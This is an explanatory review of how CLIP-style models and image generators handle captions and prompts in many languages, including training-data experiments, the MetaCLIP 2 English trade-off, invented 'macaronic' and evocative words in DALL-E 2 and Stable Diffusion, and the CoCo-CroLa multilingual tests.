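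OpenAI's model averaged 9.2%, but its accuracy varied widely by language. It got 21.1% right with French class names, 17.0% with Spanish and 15.8% with German, but only 1.9% with Chinese, 0.5% with Russian and 0.4% with Korean. One likely reason is that OpenAI's search terms were mostly English, and a Russian caption in Cyrillic would seldom match them.

Similar spelling probably also helps. Babel-ImageNet excludes words identical to the English name but keeps near matches such as French "éléphant", which may share tokens with the English word. *Utilizing Language-Image Pretraining for Efficient and Robust Bilingual Word Alignment* (2022) found the same divide with a method that uses CLIP to match words with their translations. When the researchers replaced the CLIP models for other languages with an English one, the method still worked about as well for French, Spanish, Italian and German,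 but it failed almost completely for Russian.

Japanese helps separate the two explanations because its script doesn't look like English. OpenAI's model got 4.2% right with Japanese class names, about 30 times the rate expected from guessing among 733 classes. Similar spelling can't account for much of this, so some Japanese captions must have made it into the training set despite the English search terms.

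### Does the number of captions explain the scores?

In an appendix, Geigle and colleagues compare OpenCLIP's scores in 92 languages with the number of captions LAION-5B contains in each. The rank correlation is 0.76, higher than any that Blevins and Zettlemoyer found for text models. Languages with more captions tend to score higher, but XLM-R had generally also trained on more text in those languages, and the machine translations of the test phrases are probably better. Any of these differences could raise the score.

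The caption counts are not entirely reliable either. LAION-5B supposedly has about 5 million captions in Xhosa, a South African language, and only 1.3 million in Urdu, but XLM-R's training text contained over 50 times as much Urdu as Xhosa. The language detector probably mistook many short captions in other languages for Xhosa.

More recent models show a similar pattern. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) tests whether models can match images with captions when the wrong option differs in only one detail. It covers English and 13 other languages, and native speakers corrected the translations. The amount of web text in a language predicted a model's score better than the language's similarity to English did. Azerbaijani, which had the least text, was the hardest language for every model.

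The models in *MultiInpaintCOCO* also ranked English captions above correct captions in other languages, even languages they otherwise handled well. A caption's embedding therefore seems to depend partly on its language, with English captions closer to images in general. Training on more German captions might help a model rank German captions against each other without removing the advantage of English ones.

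To find out whether captions cause better scores, one has to add some and see what happens. Geigle and colleagues did this for 16 languages. They took OpenCLIP B-32, froze it and added small trainable layers called adapters to the text encoder. For each language they trained a separate set of adapters on 100,000 images with machine-translated captions. They also tried distillation, which used the same captions and their English originals but no images. Seven of the languages show the range of results:

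| Language | Pairs in LAION-5B (approx.) | Before | After training with images | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lao | 12,000 | 0.7% | 19.7% | 24.7% |
| Sinhala | 13,000 | 3.1% | 33.7% | 38.7% |
| Burmese | 31,000 | 5.8% | 23.0% | 30.4% |
| Basque | 5 million | 17.1% | 28.9% | 36.2% |
| Persian | 21 million | 32.7% | 27.7% | 33.0% |
| Chinese | 140 million | 40.9% | 30.7% | 33.6% |
| German | 150 million | 47.8% | 39.5% | 45.9% |

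The additional captions improved results enormously for Lao, Sinhala and Burmese. Only the adapters and their training data changed, so this is good evidence that a shortage of captions was limiting performance in these languages. Just 100,000 captions were enough, perhaps because XLM-R had already learned the languages from text and only had to learn how to connect them to images.

Training on 100,000 machine translations of English captions made the model worse at Chinese and German. It had already been trained on well over 100 million captions in each language, and the translations were a poor substitute. More captions in a language help most when there are few already, and the quality of the new ones matters more as the existing number grows.

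The content of the text matters too. When Geigle and colleagues distilled with Wikipedia sentences instead of captions, Sinhala reached only 17.1%, less than half its score with captions, and German fell to 38.6%. Wikipedia sentences are often about dates, offices or ideas, which a photograph can't show.

Distilled encoders are also the main evidence that a model can handle a language without many captions originally written in it. M-CLIP L-14 scored 29.7% in low-resource languages, about six points more than the larger OpenCLIP H-14, although it never trained on web captions written by native speakers. Its developers translated the same English captions into 48 languages, so Swahili wasn't at a disadvantage to German. M-CLIP also did better than OpenCLIP in low-resource languages that were not among the 48. Geigle and colleagues suspect that OpenCLIP's longer training erased more of what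 XLM-R had learned about rare languages.

NLLB-SigLIP started with the text encoder of a translation system and was trained on captions translated into 200 languages. Its scores are nearly the same in all four groups. But a model trained on translated captions mostly learns the words for things that English speakers photograph and describe. Babel-ImageNet can't reveal this weakness, because its classes come from an English dictionary and its photos mostly from North America and Western Europe.

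### What images from non-English web pages add

Adding captions in other languages to the training data also adds the images paired with them, which may help even a model that only receives English prompts. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues took 128 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for comparing training sets, and translated all the captions into English. They then used a filter to select the best-matching pairs and trained a CLIP model on them from scratch. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model for the same number of steps on other selections from the pool.

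| Training set | Pairs (millions) | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pairs with English captions only | 16.0 | 28.3% | 66.6% | 32.7% |
| Best pairs with original captions, any language | 25.6 | 31.6% | 68.8% | 35.0% |
| The same images, captions translated afterwards | 25.6 | 30.4% | 66.8% | 33.1% |
| Best pairs chosen after translation | 25.6 | 32.9% | 70.9% | 35.9% |
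| Original and translated selections combined | 51.2 | 33.6% | 72.5% | 36.1% |

GeoDE contains photos of everyday objects from six world regions. All of these tests use English class names or captions, and more than half of ImageNet's images come from the United States and Britain, so English captions might have seemed sufficient.

When the researchers kept the same images and only translated the captions, every average in the table went down. Web captions are often strings of keywords, which the translation system was not made to handle. Results improved when the researchers selected the image-caption pairs again after translation. The filter could then score foreign captions more accurately, so many more of them passed, and about a third of the selected images changed.

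This result has limited relevance to how a model learns foreign words, because the captions were translated into English, and a model trained only on them could hardly learn German or Turkish words. The experiment shows that images from non-English pages, with their translated captions, improve a model's English performance, but it doesn't show what the foreign words themselves contribute. The model in the second row of the table was trained on data that included captions in their original languages, and it scored 3.3 points higher on ImageNet than the English-only model, but its training set was also 60% larger.

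Nguyen and colleagues then examined how the two kinds of data differ. They trained a simple classifier to predict from an image alone whether its caption was in English. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the images overlap a great deal but are not the same. A Japanese caption may name the "kiji", Japan's national bird, which English captions rarely mention. The researchers note that even ordinary objects, such as stoves, can look different. Consistent differences like these may lead contrastive training to keep German and English captions slightly apart.

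The English and non-English captions also differ in content. The researchers compared them using MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text up to a maximum of 1. They ran all the captions, including the English ones, through the translation system so that its quirks would affect both groups equally. Two random samples of English captions scored 0.957, but English and non-English captions scored only 0.616.

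Part of this difference could reflect the different images. An earlier study by Ye and colleagues, which Nguyen and colleagues built on, avoids this problem by comparing captions for the same 3,600 images. Together, captions in several languages covered more than captions in one language did. But image-captioning systems generated the captions, so they are only indirect evidence of what people would mention.

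However, adding languages doesn't fill every gap. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines things that people rarely mention in captions, such as what is absent from a picture. On its tests, a model by Nguyen and colleagues did worse than one trained only on English captions from LAION. The paper concludes that speakers of all languages leave these things out. That may be right, but the comparison also involves very different amounts of data. The largest training set in the table above has 51 million pairs, while LAION's English collections have 400 million or more.

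### Do other languages make a model worse at English?

A model has a limited number of parameters, and each new language needs some of them. Researchers call the resulting loss in performance the "curse of multilinguality". For example, Chen and colleagues trained AltCLIP on nine languages, including Chinese but not German. It scored 53.4% on Babel-ImageNet with Chinese class names but only 28.0% with German ones. M-CLIP L-14, which started from the same text encoder and English teacher but trained on more languages, scored 40.9% in Chinese and 46.4% in German.

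Training on many languages can also make a model worse in English. When Zhai and colleagues trained their model on 100 languages, it scored 1.5 points lower on ImageNet than their English version. Google later returned to mostly English training data (90%) for SigLIP 2. That model scores 83.2% on ImageNet, compared with 80.6% for a multilingual predecessor of the same size, but it does worse in other languages. Google also changed many other things, so the difference may not be due to the languages alone.

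The most thorough test of this trade-off is by Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*. They trained CLIP models from scratch on web images with captions in over 300 languages, without translation or distillation. About 44% of the captions were in English. The table gives the number of pairs the model processed in training, counting repeats, and its accuracy on ImageNet and on a version of Babel-ImageNet with 280 languages. (The averages are not comparable with those for the 100 languages above.)

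| Image encoder | Captions | Pairs processed (billions) | ImageNet, English | Babel-ImageNet, 280 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-14 | English | 13 | 79.5% | – |
| L-14 | All languages | 29 | 78.8% | 44.2% |
| H-14 | English | 13 | 80.4% | – |
| H-14 | Non-English | 17 | 71.4% | 49.9% |
| H-14 | All languages | 13 | 79.5% | 47.1% |
| H-14 | All languages | 29 | 81.3% | 50.2% |

When trained on 13 billion pairs in all languages, the H-14 model scored 0.9 points lower in English than the English-only model, which isn't surprising because it processed fewer than half as many English pairs. When trained on 29 billion pairs, it processed as many English pairs as the English-only model, plus the foreign ones, and scored 0.9 points higher. The smaller L-14 model still lost 0.7 points under the same conditions. Chuang and colleagues conclude that the loss in English comes from training at too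 small a scale, and that a large enough model benefits from both English and foreign data.

However, the best multilingual model, H-14, also processed 2.3 times as many image-caption pairs as the English-only model, in batches 2.3 times as large. Chuang and colleagues didn't train an English-only model with that many pairs and that batch size. Their results show that a large model can learn hundreds of languages without getting worse at English, but they don't prove that the foreign captions caused the improvement.

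Their test on photographs of landmarks gives a cleaner comparison, because the H-14 model processed 13 billion pairs both times and only the mix of captions and images changed. It scored 52.8% when trained with English captions and 65.8% with captions in all languages. People presumably photograph and name the landmarks in their own country more often than people elsewhere do, which fits the differences that Nguyen and colleagues found.

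The model trained without English captions still got 71.4% right on ImageNet with English class names, although a language detector had removed the captions it identified as English. The model must have learned English from mislabelled captions, from English words and brand names in foreign captions, and from words that English shares with other languages. This effect is much larger than that of stray foreign text in English collections. OpenAI's mainly English model got only 21.1% right in French, its best result among the high-resource languages. English words are much more common in captions around the world than French words are in English captions.

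How developers select the captions also affects how much accuracy the model loses when foreign-language text is added. Like OpenAI, Chuang and colleagues chose captions that matched a list of search terms. In tests with a small model, they first used an English list and admitted only English captions, and the model scored 67.5% on ImageNet. Admitting captions in any language that matched the English list lowered this to 66.9%. When they merged all the languages' lists, accuracy fell to 62.1%. One problem with a merged list is that a word like "mit" is a common preposition in German but means something else in English.

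Using a separate list of terms for each language and limiting how often common terms could appear brought accuracy back up to 64.7%. The limits had to differ between languages because a limit that suits English is too high for a language with few captions, where the most common terms would crowd out the rare ones.

Later work on other kinds of models points to a similar role for model size. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) studied models that read text as images. The researchers added languages while keeping the amount of data for each language fixed. Performance in the original languages still declined, and new languages in a familiar script hurt it as much as languages in new scripts. A larger model more than made up for the loss. This supports the idea that languages compete for capacity within a model even when they don't compete for training data.

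Other recent experiments found no loss in English performance. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that multilingual training did not reduce accuracy on English questions about images. *UberWeb* (2026) trained text models on English and one other language at a time. Selecting better non-English text, while leaving the English text unchanged, raised English scores for 12 of the 13 languages, by an average of 1.2% relative to the original score.

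*Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) compared CLIP models by how well their scores for English captions agreed with human ratings. A multilingual H-14 model trained on LAION data came second, behind an English-only model of the same size from Apple. The two models had different training data, and Apple's also used higher-resolution images, so the gap can't be attributed to the difference in languages.

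A large share of English, in turn, seems to harm performance in other languages mainly when it replaces text in those languages. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tested this with text models of 1.1 billion parameters. When the total amount of text was fixed, performance in other languages stayed fairly stable until English made up about 40% of it. When the researchers kept 90 billion tokens of non-English text and added English on top, performance in the other languages did not drop.

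## Why can pieces of foreign words call up a picture?

When a prompt called for writing in the picture, DALL-E 2 usually produced gibberish. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) claimed that this gibberish was not random. They asked for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", copied the garbled text out of the picture and used pieces of it as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds.

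Daras and Dimakis found "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" in the same way, and it sometimes produced pictures of bugs. When they put the word "eating" between the bird string and the bug string, some pictures showed birds eating bugs. They concluded that DALL-E 2 seemed to have a hidden vocabulary.

### Did DALL-E 2 have a hidden vocabulary?

The claim is that these strings work as prompts and that they already had the same meaning in the picture where they first appeared. The evidence that they work as prompts is mixed. The bird string was the most reliable, although it sometimes produced flying insects when the researchers asked for it in different styles. The bug string produced bugs about half the time and mostly other animals the rest of the time. Some of the garbled text produced unrelated pictures, and Daras and Dimakis write that other reliable strings were hard to find.

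There is less support for the idea that the lettering meant anything. It seemed to fit in one case, where text from a picture of two whales talking about food produced images of seafood. But the farmers were supposed to be talking about vegetables, and one of their strings produced images of birds. Daras and Dimakis suggest that the birds may have been interfering with the vegetables, but that kind of explanation would fit almost anything found on a farm. In a Twitter thread, Bach (2022) accepted that the bird string worked but called its connection to the lettering spurious, because DALL-E 2 wrote different strings every time.

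Millière offered a simpler explanation for the birds. Swifts belong to the family Apodidae and weaver birds to Ploceidae. When CLIP's tokenizer splits these names, their opening tokens also occur in "Apoploe vesrreaitais". If captions of bird photos in the training data included the scientific names, training could have linked those tokens to birds. Daras and Dimakis had looked for misspelled words from other languages and found none, which makes sense if the string combines the beginnings of two names rather than misspelling either.

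Millière says only that shared tokens may explain part of the effect. *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* (The Conversation, June 2022) also describes tokens and Latin names as plausible but incomplete explanations, partly because removing single letters from the gibberish changed the pictures in very specific ways.

That observation is still consistent with an explanation based on tokens, because losing one letter can change how the tokenizer splits a word. For example, the toy tokenizer by Sennrich and colleagues splits "lowest" into "low" and "est", but without the "s" it produces "low", "e" and "t". A text encoder would receive quite different input from two strings that look almost the same to a reader.

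### Building a bird from four languages

Millière wanted a more dependable method than copying gibberish from pictures. He joined pieces of words that mean the same thing in different languages, and called the results macaronic, an old term for text that mixes languages. This is how he made "uccoisegeljaros":

| Piece | Source word | Language |
|---|---|---|
| ucc | uccelli | Italian |
| oise | oiseaux | French |
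| gel | Vögel | German |
| jaros | pájaros | Spanish |

The pieces in the table are not necessarily the tokens that reach the text encoder, because the tokenizer applies its merges only to the finished string. Byte pair encoding also usually treats the end of a word as a symbol, so "gel" at the end of a German word can become a different token from "gel" in the middle of an invented one.

The method doesn't seem to depend on keeping tokens intact. Millière cut words without following CLIP's token boundaries to make "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro", and reports that these produced birds just as well.

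Most of the pieces would be poor prompts on their own. To an English reader, "gel" suggests a hair product, and the Oise is a river in France. But what the pieces have in common is birds, and a simplified calculation shows why that could be enough. Suppose that each piece has an embedding whose cosine similarity with the direction for birds is c, and that the rest of each embedding points in its own unrelated direction. The average of k such embeddings then has a similarity with birds of

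c√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c²)

With c = 0.3, one piece scores 0.30, two score 0.41 and four score 0.53. The hair product and the river each appear in only one piece, so averaging weakens them. Several weak hints of the same meaning could strengthen each other in a similar way in a real text encoder, although it doesn't simply average its tokens.

Millière made words for other subjects by the same method. "Coniglapkaninc" combines the Italian, French and German words for "rabbit" (coniglio, lapin and Kaninchen), and "feuerpompbomber" is meant to suggest a firefighter. DALL-E 2 drew both as intended. An English reader would take the "bomber" in the second word for an aircraft, but it comes from the Spanish "bombero". The German "Feuer" (fire) and "pomp", from the Italian or French word for "firefighter", may have been enough to settle the meaning.

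Some of his other words are weaker evidence that the model had learned foreign vocabulary. "Educbildacion" begins and ends much like "education", and "insekafetti" resembles "insect", so the model might have learned to interpret both from English captions alone. His words for birds and rabbits are stronger evidence, because their parts have little in common with the usual English names.

The invented words also worked to some extent inside English sentences. One prompt, "An eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling, digital art", asked for a lizard eating a butterfly. The invented words name only the two animals, so the grammar is still English.

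The method also works with English alone. Millière joined pairs of English words, such as "happy" and "cheerful" in "happeerful", and got suitable pictures of people. Foreign pieces should therefore work for the same reason as English ones, if the model has learned what they mean. But on Babel-ImageNet, OpenAI's CLIP usually failed even with whole French and German words. Birds, rabbits and butterflies are common subjects with common names, so pieces of rarer foreign words may well fail.

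Millière gives no success rates, so we don't know how often the method fails. He shows sample pictures for each word and says he did not cherry-pick the pictures for his additional examples, but he doesn't report how many words he tried and discarded. He also did not test control strings, such as random letters of the same length or pieces of words with unrelated meanings. He used only English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, which share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary, so it is unclear whether pieces of Finnish or Turkish words would work, let alone words that mix scripts.

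### Invented villages and species

Millière also tried evocative words, which resemble a class of real words but don't have to contain a meaningful part of any of them. "Woldenbüchel", which looks like the name of a small place in a German-speaking country, produced images of a German or Austrian village. "Valtorigiano" produced images of an old Italian town.

He did the same with two-part names in mock Latin, modeled on the names biologists give species. The made-up names "ceralineus rabaventis", "rygamera pultris" and "bogirus bogirae" produced pictures of living things. He also gave two invented medicine names, "vacyloraxin" and "walbotricypofen", as examples.

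Contrastive training could lead to this result without anyone intending it. Most village names are so rare that the text encoder has little chance to link each one to its own village. But if many names with German-looking endings appear with similar pictures, the encoder can learn what those pictures have in common and apply it to a name that wasn't in its training data. The same applies to species names, since a caption with an unfamiliar Latin name very likely belongs to a photo of an animal or a plant.

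It is hard to be sure that an invented name has no meaningful parts. DALL-E 2 produced a historic French town from "Beaussoncour", which begins with the French word "beau" (beautiful) and ends almost like the many French place names in "-court". "Valtorigiano" starts with "val", meaning valley. A model might respond to one of these parts rather than to the whole name.

Evocative words are also less precise. "Ceralineus rabaventis" may call up an animal, but nothing in the name determines which one. Millière got more control by adding pieces of English words to the mock Latin:

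| Invented name | English words in it | Pictures from DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cutiosus adorablensis | cute, adorable | cute mammals |
| watosus swimensis | water, swimming | aquatic animals |
| flyosus wingensis | flying, winged | flying insects |
| scariosus ferocianensis | scary, ferocious | scorpions and other creepy-crawlies |

The two effects seem to work together in these names. The Latin endings suggest an animal, and the English pieces narrow down what kind. Without the endings, "water" and "swimming" could just as easily have produced a picture of a swimming pool.

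### Why did some words fail in DALL-E mini?

Millière gave some of his prompts to DALL-E mini as well, a smaller, freely available generator from 2021. Despite the name, it is not a reduced version of DALL-E 2. All of the following words worked in DALL-E 2:

| Macaronic word | Meaning of its parts | Pictures from DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|
| insekafetti | bugs | as intended |
| falaiscoglieklippantilado | cliff | as intended |
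| avflugzereo | plane | as intended |
| educbildacion | education | as intended |
| maripofarterling | butterfly | as intended |
| farpapmaripterling | butterfly | mushrooms |
| voiscellpajaraux | birds | houses |
| eidelucertlagarzard | lizard | houses |

Five of the eight carried over, so at least some macaronic words work in more than one system. But he chose which examples to show, so five in eight can't be treated as a success rate.

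The houses may not be a complete failure. Millière points out that they looked French, as do the words "voiscellpajaraux" and "eidelucertlagarzard", so DALL-E mini may have treated these strings as evocative words. Similarly, "Beaussoncour" kept its association with France even though the subject changed from a town in DALL-E 2 to what looked like 17th-century French portraits in DALL-E mini.

He suggests that larger models trained on larger datasets may respond to more macaronic words because they learn stronger links between pieces of words and pictures. His evidence is that some words worked only in DALL-E 2, while none seemed to work only in DALL-E mini. This explanation is plausible, but comparing two models isn't enough to establish that size is responsible. DALL-E mini was also trained on different data, uses the tokenizer from a text model called BART, and doesn't generate pictures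 by diffusion. Any of these differences could change what an invented word produces. For example, DALL-E mini may have failed on "voiscellpajaraux" because its training data contained fewer captions with "oiseaux" or "pájaros".

The way the words were chosen could also explain why no word worked only in DALL-E mini. Millière presents his words as prompts for DALL-E 2 and then tries them on DALL-E mini. If he dropped words that failed in DALL-E 2, he would also have dropped any that worked only in DALL-E mini. Testing the effect of size would require several models with the same data, tokenizer and design but different numbers of parameters, and a list of words chosen before generating any pictures.

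### How often do invented words produce consistent pictures?

*Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) seems to be the largest controlled test of invented words on an unmodified generator. Fraser used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model whose text encoder is CLIP. He built 200 words from English letter groups that tend to go with certain meanings, such as "cr-" in "crash" and "crush" or "-oid" in "android". For comparison, he added pronounceable random strings, such as "diwoz", and unpronounceable ones, such as "nkblq".

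The model generated 16 pictures for each string, 5,664 in all. Fraser then used CLIP to find each picture's nearest neighbour among the others and recorded how often the two came from the same string. A score of 1 means they always did. If the pictures had nothing to do with their prompts, the score would be about 0.003, because only 15 of the other 5,663 pictures share a given picture's prompt.

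| Strings | Number | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words built from English letter groups | 200 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Random, pronounceable | 100 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Random, unpronounceable | 50 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Known words | 4 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The known words were "mushroom", "fungus", "goblin" and "crungus". "Crungus" is itself a made-up word that became popular in 2022 because image generators kept drawing much the same creature for it.

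Even random strings often produce somewhat consistent pictures. Three of the 150 strings reached a perfect score. "Gopis" are the milkmaids in stories about the Hindu god Krishna, "coxen" matches the name of an Australian bird, Coxen's fig-parrot, and "wtxmtb" has no known meaning. Any large enough search will turn up a few strings like these, so Daras and Dimakis could have found some reliable prompts even if the lettering in DALL-E 2's pictures was unrelated to what the pictures showed.

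Seven of the 200 constructed words also reached a perfect score. One of them, "skogum", produced forests. Fraser had built it from English letter groups and noticed only afterwards that "skog" is Swedish for "forest". The example is a useful addition to Millière's because it comes from a sixth language and nobody designed it to evoke forests. However, Fraser looked for hidden meanings only in words with perfect scores. Other strings may contain foreign words that had no effect, so this one success doesn't show how often foreign pieces influence the image.

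Fraser set aside "skogum" and three other words because they contained real words or names, such as "crash" in "crashor". He regards the remaining three as new concepts built from sound patterns alone: "snudgeoid" (robots), "crashax" (off-road vehicles) and "broomix" (characters in the style of Franco-Belgian comics). But "crashax" also contains "crash", and "broomix" contains "broom" and the ending of "Asterix". By the standard he applied to "crashor", only "snudgeoid" might remain, though it ends like "android" and "humanoid".

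The averages have the same problem, because his list of beginnings and middles can produce whole English words, including "skunk", "sloth" and "sludge", while the random strings contain such words only by accident. The higher scores for constructed words may therefore come mostly from recognisable pieces. Sound itself probably matters little, since the text encoder receives only tokens, and the difference between pronounceable and unpronounceable random strings was not statistically significant.

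A consistent picture isn't necessarily meaningful, because a string that always produced the same odd texture would score just as high. Fraser acknowledges that people would have to judge whether the pictures for a word all show the same thing.

### Shared tokens, similar spelling or the overall look?

An invented word can resemble real words in at least three ways:

- **Shared tokens.** The word contains a token that also occurs in real words, as "Apoploe vesrreaitais" does with the bird families.
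- **Similar spelling.** The word is close to one particular real word, as a typing error is. The encoder could learn from misspelled captions that different series of tokens belong with the same pictures.
- **Overall look.** The word follows the pattern of a whole class, such as French place names, without being close to any one member.

All three have to work through tokens, because the encoder has no other access to the spelling. The meaning could come from individual tokens or from a pattern across several of them.

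There is some evidence that shared tokens matter beyond shared letters, although it comes from text. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a study of how language models handle made-up words, cites a 2025 finding by Haslett and Cai that words that share a token are closer in meaning than words that share an equally long string of letters. This held even for words without a common stem or ending, such as "purse" and "bursary".

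Tokens would also explain why similar strings sometimes produce different images. "Farpapmaripterling" and "maripofarterling" both use pieces of the Italian, Spanish and German words for "butterfly", but DALL-E mini drew mushrooms for the first and butterflies for the second. Rearranging the pieces changes how the tokenizer splits the string. Spelling could also explain the difference, because "maripofarterling" begins with the first six of the eight letters in the Spanish word, "mariposa".

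The success of "oisvogajaro" suggests that a macaronic word need not keep the tokens of the original words. So does the success of five macaronic words in both DALL-E 2 and DALL-E mini, whose tokenizers may split them differently. Shared tokens could still play a role, though. A word built from arbitrarily cut pieces can still contain tokens that occur in other bird names, and the two tokenizers may split the important parts of a word the same way.

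*Kiki or Bouba?* (Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) provides the best evidence that general letter patterns have an effect. It builds on a well-known finding in psychology that most people shown a spiky shape and a round one call the spiky one "kiki" and the round one "bouba". The researchers made up 648 three-syllable words in which the last syllable repeats the first. Half used letters that people tend to find sharp, as in "kitaki", and half used letters they tend to find round, as in "bodubo".

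They put each word into the prompt "a 3D rendering of a ... shaped object" and had Stable Diffusion generate 50 pictures. They scored the pictures along the direction in CLIP's embedding space that leads from round to sharp, which they found using 20 English adjectives, ten like "spiky" and ten like "plump". For a random pair of one "sharp" and one "round" word, the pictures for the "sharp" word scored higher 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 77% when they compared the words' text embeddings without generating any pictures.

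The effect is real but small. A corner-counting program that doesn't depend on CLIP found an average of 12.75 corners in pictures for "sharp" words and 11.47 in pictures for "round" ones. When 75 people had to match pairs of these words to pictures made from them, they were right only 55% of the time. "Kiki" and "bouba" themselves were easier, with 73% correct.

Alper and Averbuch-Elor also tested Kandinsky, a generator that uses a multilingual version of CLIP as its text encoder. They put the same invented words into prompts in Finnish, Indonesian, Hungarian and Lithuanian. The "sharp" words scored higher in 60% to 73% of comparisons, so the effect isn't limited to English prompts.

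Other researchers doubt that these models connect sounds with shapes as people do. In *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025) tested two versions of CLIP with pairs of shapes that differed only in whether their outlines were curved or jagged. The models matched real adjectives to the shapes but did not consistently match invented words. *What does Kiki look like?* (2024) found no such connection in BLIP2 and ViLT, while the results for CLIP and GPT-4o depended on the method.

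Kouwenhoven and colleagues also report that Iida and Funakura tried to repeat the original experiment with Japanese models and didn't find the effect. In Japanese, several words for round or chubby things begin with "p", such as "pocha-pocha" and "puku-puku", although people usually associate that sound with sharpness. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that the method in *Kiki or Bouba?* detects links between spelling and meaning that are specific to a language.

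That fits the explanation of evocative words rather well, though it is a serious objection to a claim about sound and human perception. "Woldenbüchel" can call up a picture only if a model has learned how spelling relates to meaning in a particular language. The experiment can't show how the model does this, because Alper and Averbuch-Elor tested the whole system without separating the contribution of tokens from that of the text encoder's later layers.

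Similar spelling also has some support as an explanation. Alper and Averbuch-Elor noticed that invented words which happened to resemble a real English word could produce pictures of the corresponding object. They give examples but don't report how often this happened, and words with similar spellings often share tokens, so shared tokens could also explain the result.

The observations suggest that recognisable pieces determine specific subjects, such as birds or forests, while a word's overall look contributes a general category or setting, such as an animal or a French town. "Watosus swimensis" seems to use both. The effect of similar spelling is the hardest to isolate. One could compare one-letter misspellings of the same word, some that keep most of its tokens and some that break them up. If the model failed only on the misspellings that break up the tokens, that would be strong evidence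 that shared tokens explain the effect.

### What happens when the pieces disagree?

The parts of a macaronic word all point to the same thing, but an invented word can also suggest two different things. Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, examined what Stable Diffusion does with an input halfway between two meanings. They took 1,000 random pairs of English nouns and mixed the embeddings of each pair:

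mixed embedding = r × (embedding of noun A) + (1 − r) × (embedding of noun B)

For each mixture, the model generated ten pictures, and a CLIP-based detector checked them for both nouns. The researchers counted a pair as blended if at least two of the ten pictures showed both. At r = 0.5, 62% of the pairs blended. A mixture of "armour" and "spider", for example, could produce an armoured spider. At r = 0.1, when noun B dominated, only 14% of the pairs blended.

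This experiment used the original Stable Diffusion, so it shows directly that the generator can turn an embedding between two meanings into a picture of both, but it doesn't show that an invented word would have such an embedding.

Matsuhira and colleagues generated pictures from invented words by replacing CLIP's text encoder with one that takes pronunciation as input. They trained it to place an invented word near real words that sound like it. "Broin" produced mixtures of a brain and a bone, and "blour" produced mixtures of a flower and flour. "Calve" produced pictures of calves and caves, but it is a real English verb meaning to give birth to a calf.

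Of 242 invented words, 55% to 71% produced blends, depending on how the researchers converted the new encoder's output into the form that Stable Diffusion needs. They started with 270 words and removed those that lay much closer to one real word than to another, a selection that favours blends. The method with the highest rate also produced the most abstract pictures, in which the detector is more likely to make mistakes.

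Since the researchers built the link to similar-sounding words into the encoder, these results can't explain why an ordinary generator draws birds for "uccoisegeljaros". They are more useful for understanding what happens after the text encoder has finished. If the pieces of an invented word lead to an embedding between two subjects, the picture may well contain both. If the pieces all lead to the same subject, there is no second subject to blend in.

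No one appears to have published measurements of how image generators released since 2025 respond to macaronic or evocative words. Fraser's test is from February 2026, but it used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and he says his results still need checking on SDXL, FLUX and DALL-E 3.

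## How well do image generators understand prompts in other languages?

Whole words in real languages are easier to test than invented ones because they have a right answer. The German word "Hund", for example, should produce a dog. Saxon and Wang (2023) tested 193 everyday nouns this way in *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*, including "dog", "airplane", "guitar" and "snow". Their test, CoCo-CroLa (for "Conceptual Coverage Across Languages"), covers English, Spanish, German, simplified Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Indonesian.

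They gave nine models from 2021 and 2022 the prompt "a photograph of ..." with each noun in each language, and had them generate ten pictures every time. That makes 13,510 pictures per model, and CLIP's image encoder served as the judge. Saxon and Wang turned each picture into an embedding and used cosine similarity to check for three properties:

- Self-consistency: the ten pictures for a word should resemble one another. The score is their average similarity, leaving out each picture's comparison with itself.
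- Distinctiveness: the pictures should differ from those the model draws for other words in the same language. The score is the average similarity with a random selection of those other pictures, so a low number is good.
- Correctness: the pictures should show the right thing. One score, Wc, is their average similarity with the embedding of the English word. The other, cross-consistency or Xc, compares them with the pictures the same model draws for the English word.

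Cross-consistency is the main measure. For n pictures from each language,

Xc = (1 / n²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (cosine similarity of aᵢ and bⱼ)

where aᵢ is the embedding of picture i from the foreign word and bⱼ is the embedding of picture j from the English word. Suppose a model draws two dogs from the Spanish word and two from the English one, and the four similarities are 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. Xc is then 0.7. With ten pictures from each language, it is the average of 100 comparisons.

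This saves the researchers from defining what a correct picture of each noun looks like, but it makes the model's own English pictures the standard for correctness. If a model draws stingrays badly in English, a perfect stingray drawn from the Spanish word will get a low score.

The table shows average cross-consistency, multiplied by 100, for five of the nine models:

| Model | English | Spanish | German | Indonesian | Chinese | Japanese | Hebrew |
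|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E Mega | 81 | 65 | 64 | 51 | 29 | 32 | 28 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 69 | 46 | 40 | 34 | 26 | 34 | 24 |
| DALL-E 2 | 61 | 55 | 54 | 42 | 44 | 42 | 36 |
| AltDiffusion | 64 | 59 | 49 | 43 | 55 | 55 | 38 |
| CogView 2 | 37 | 42 | 39 | 42 | 62 | 40 | 38 |

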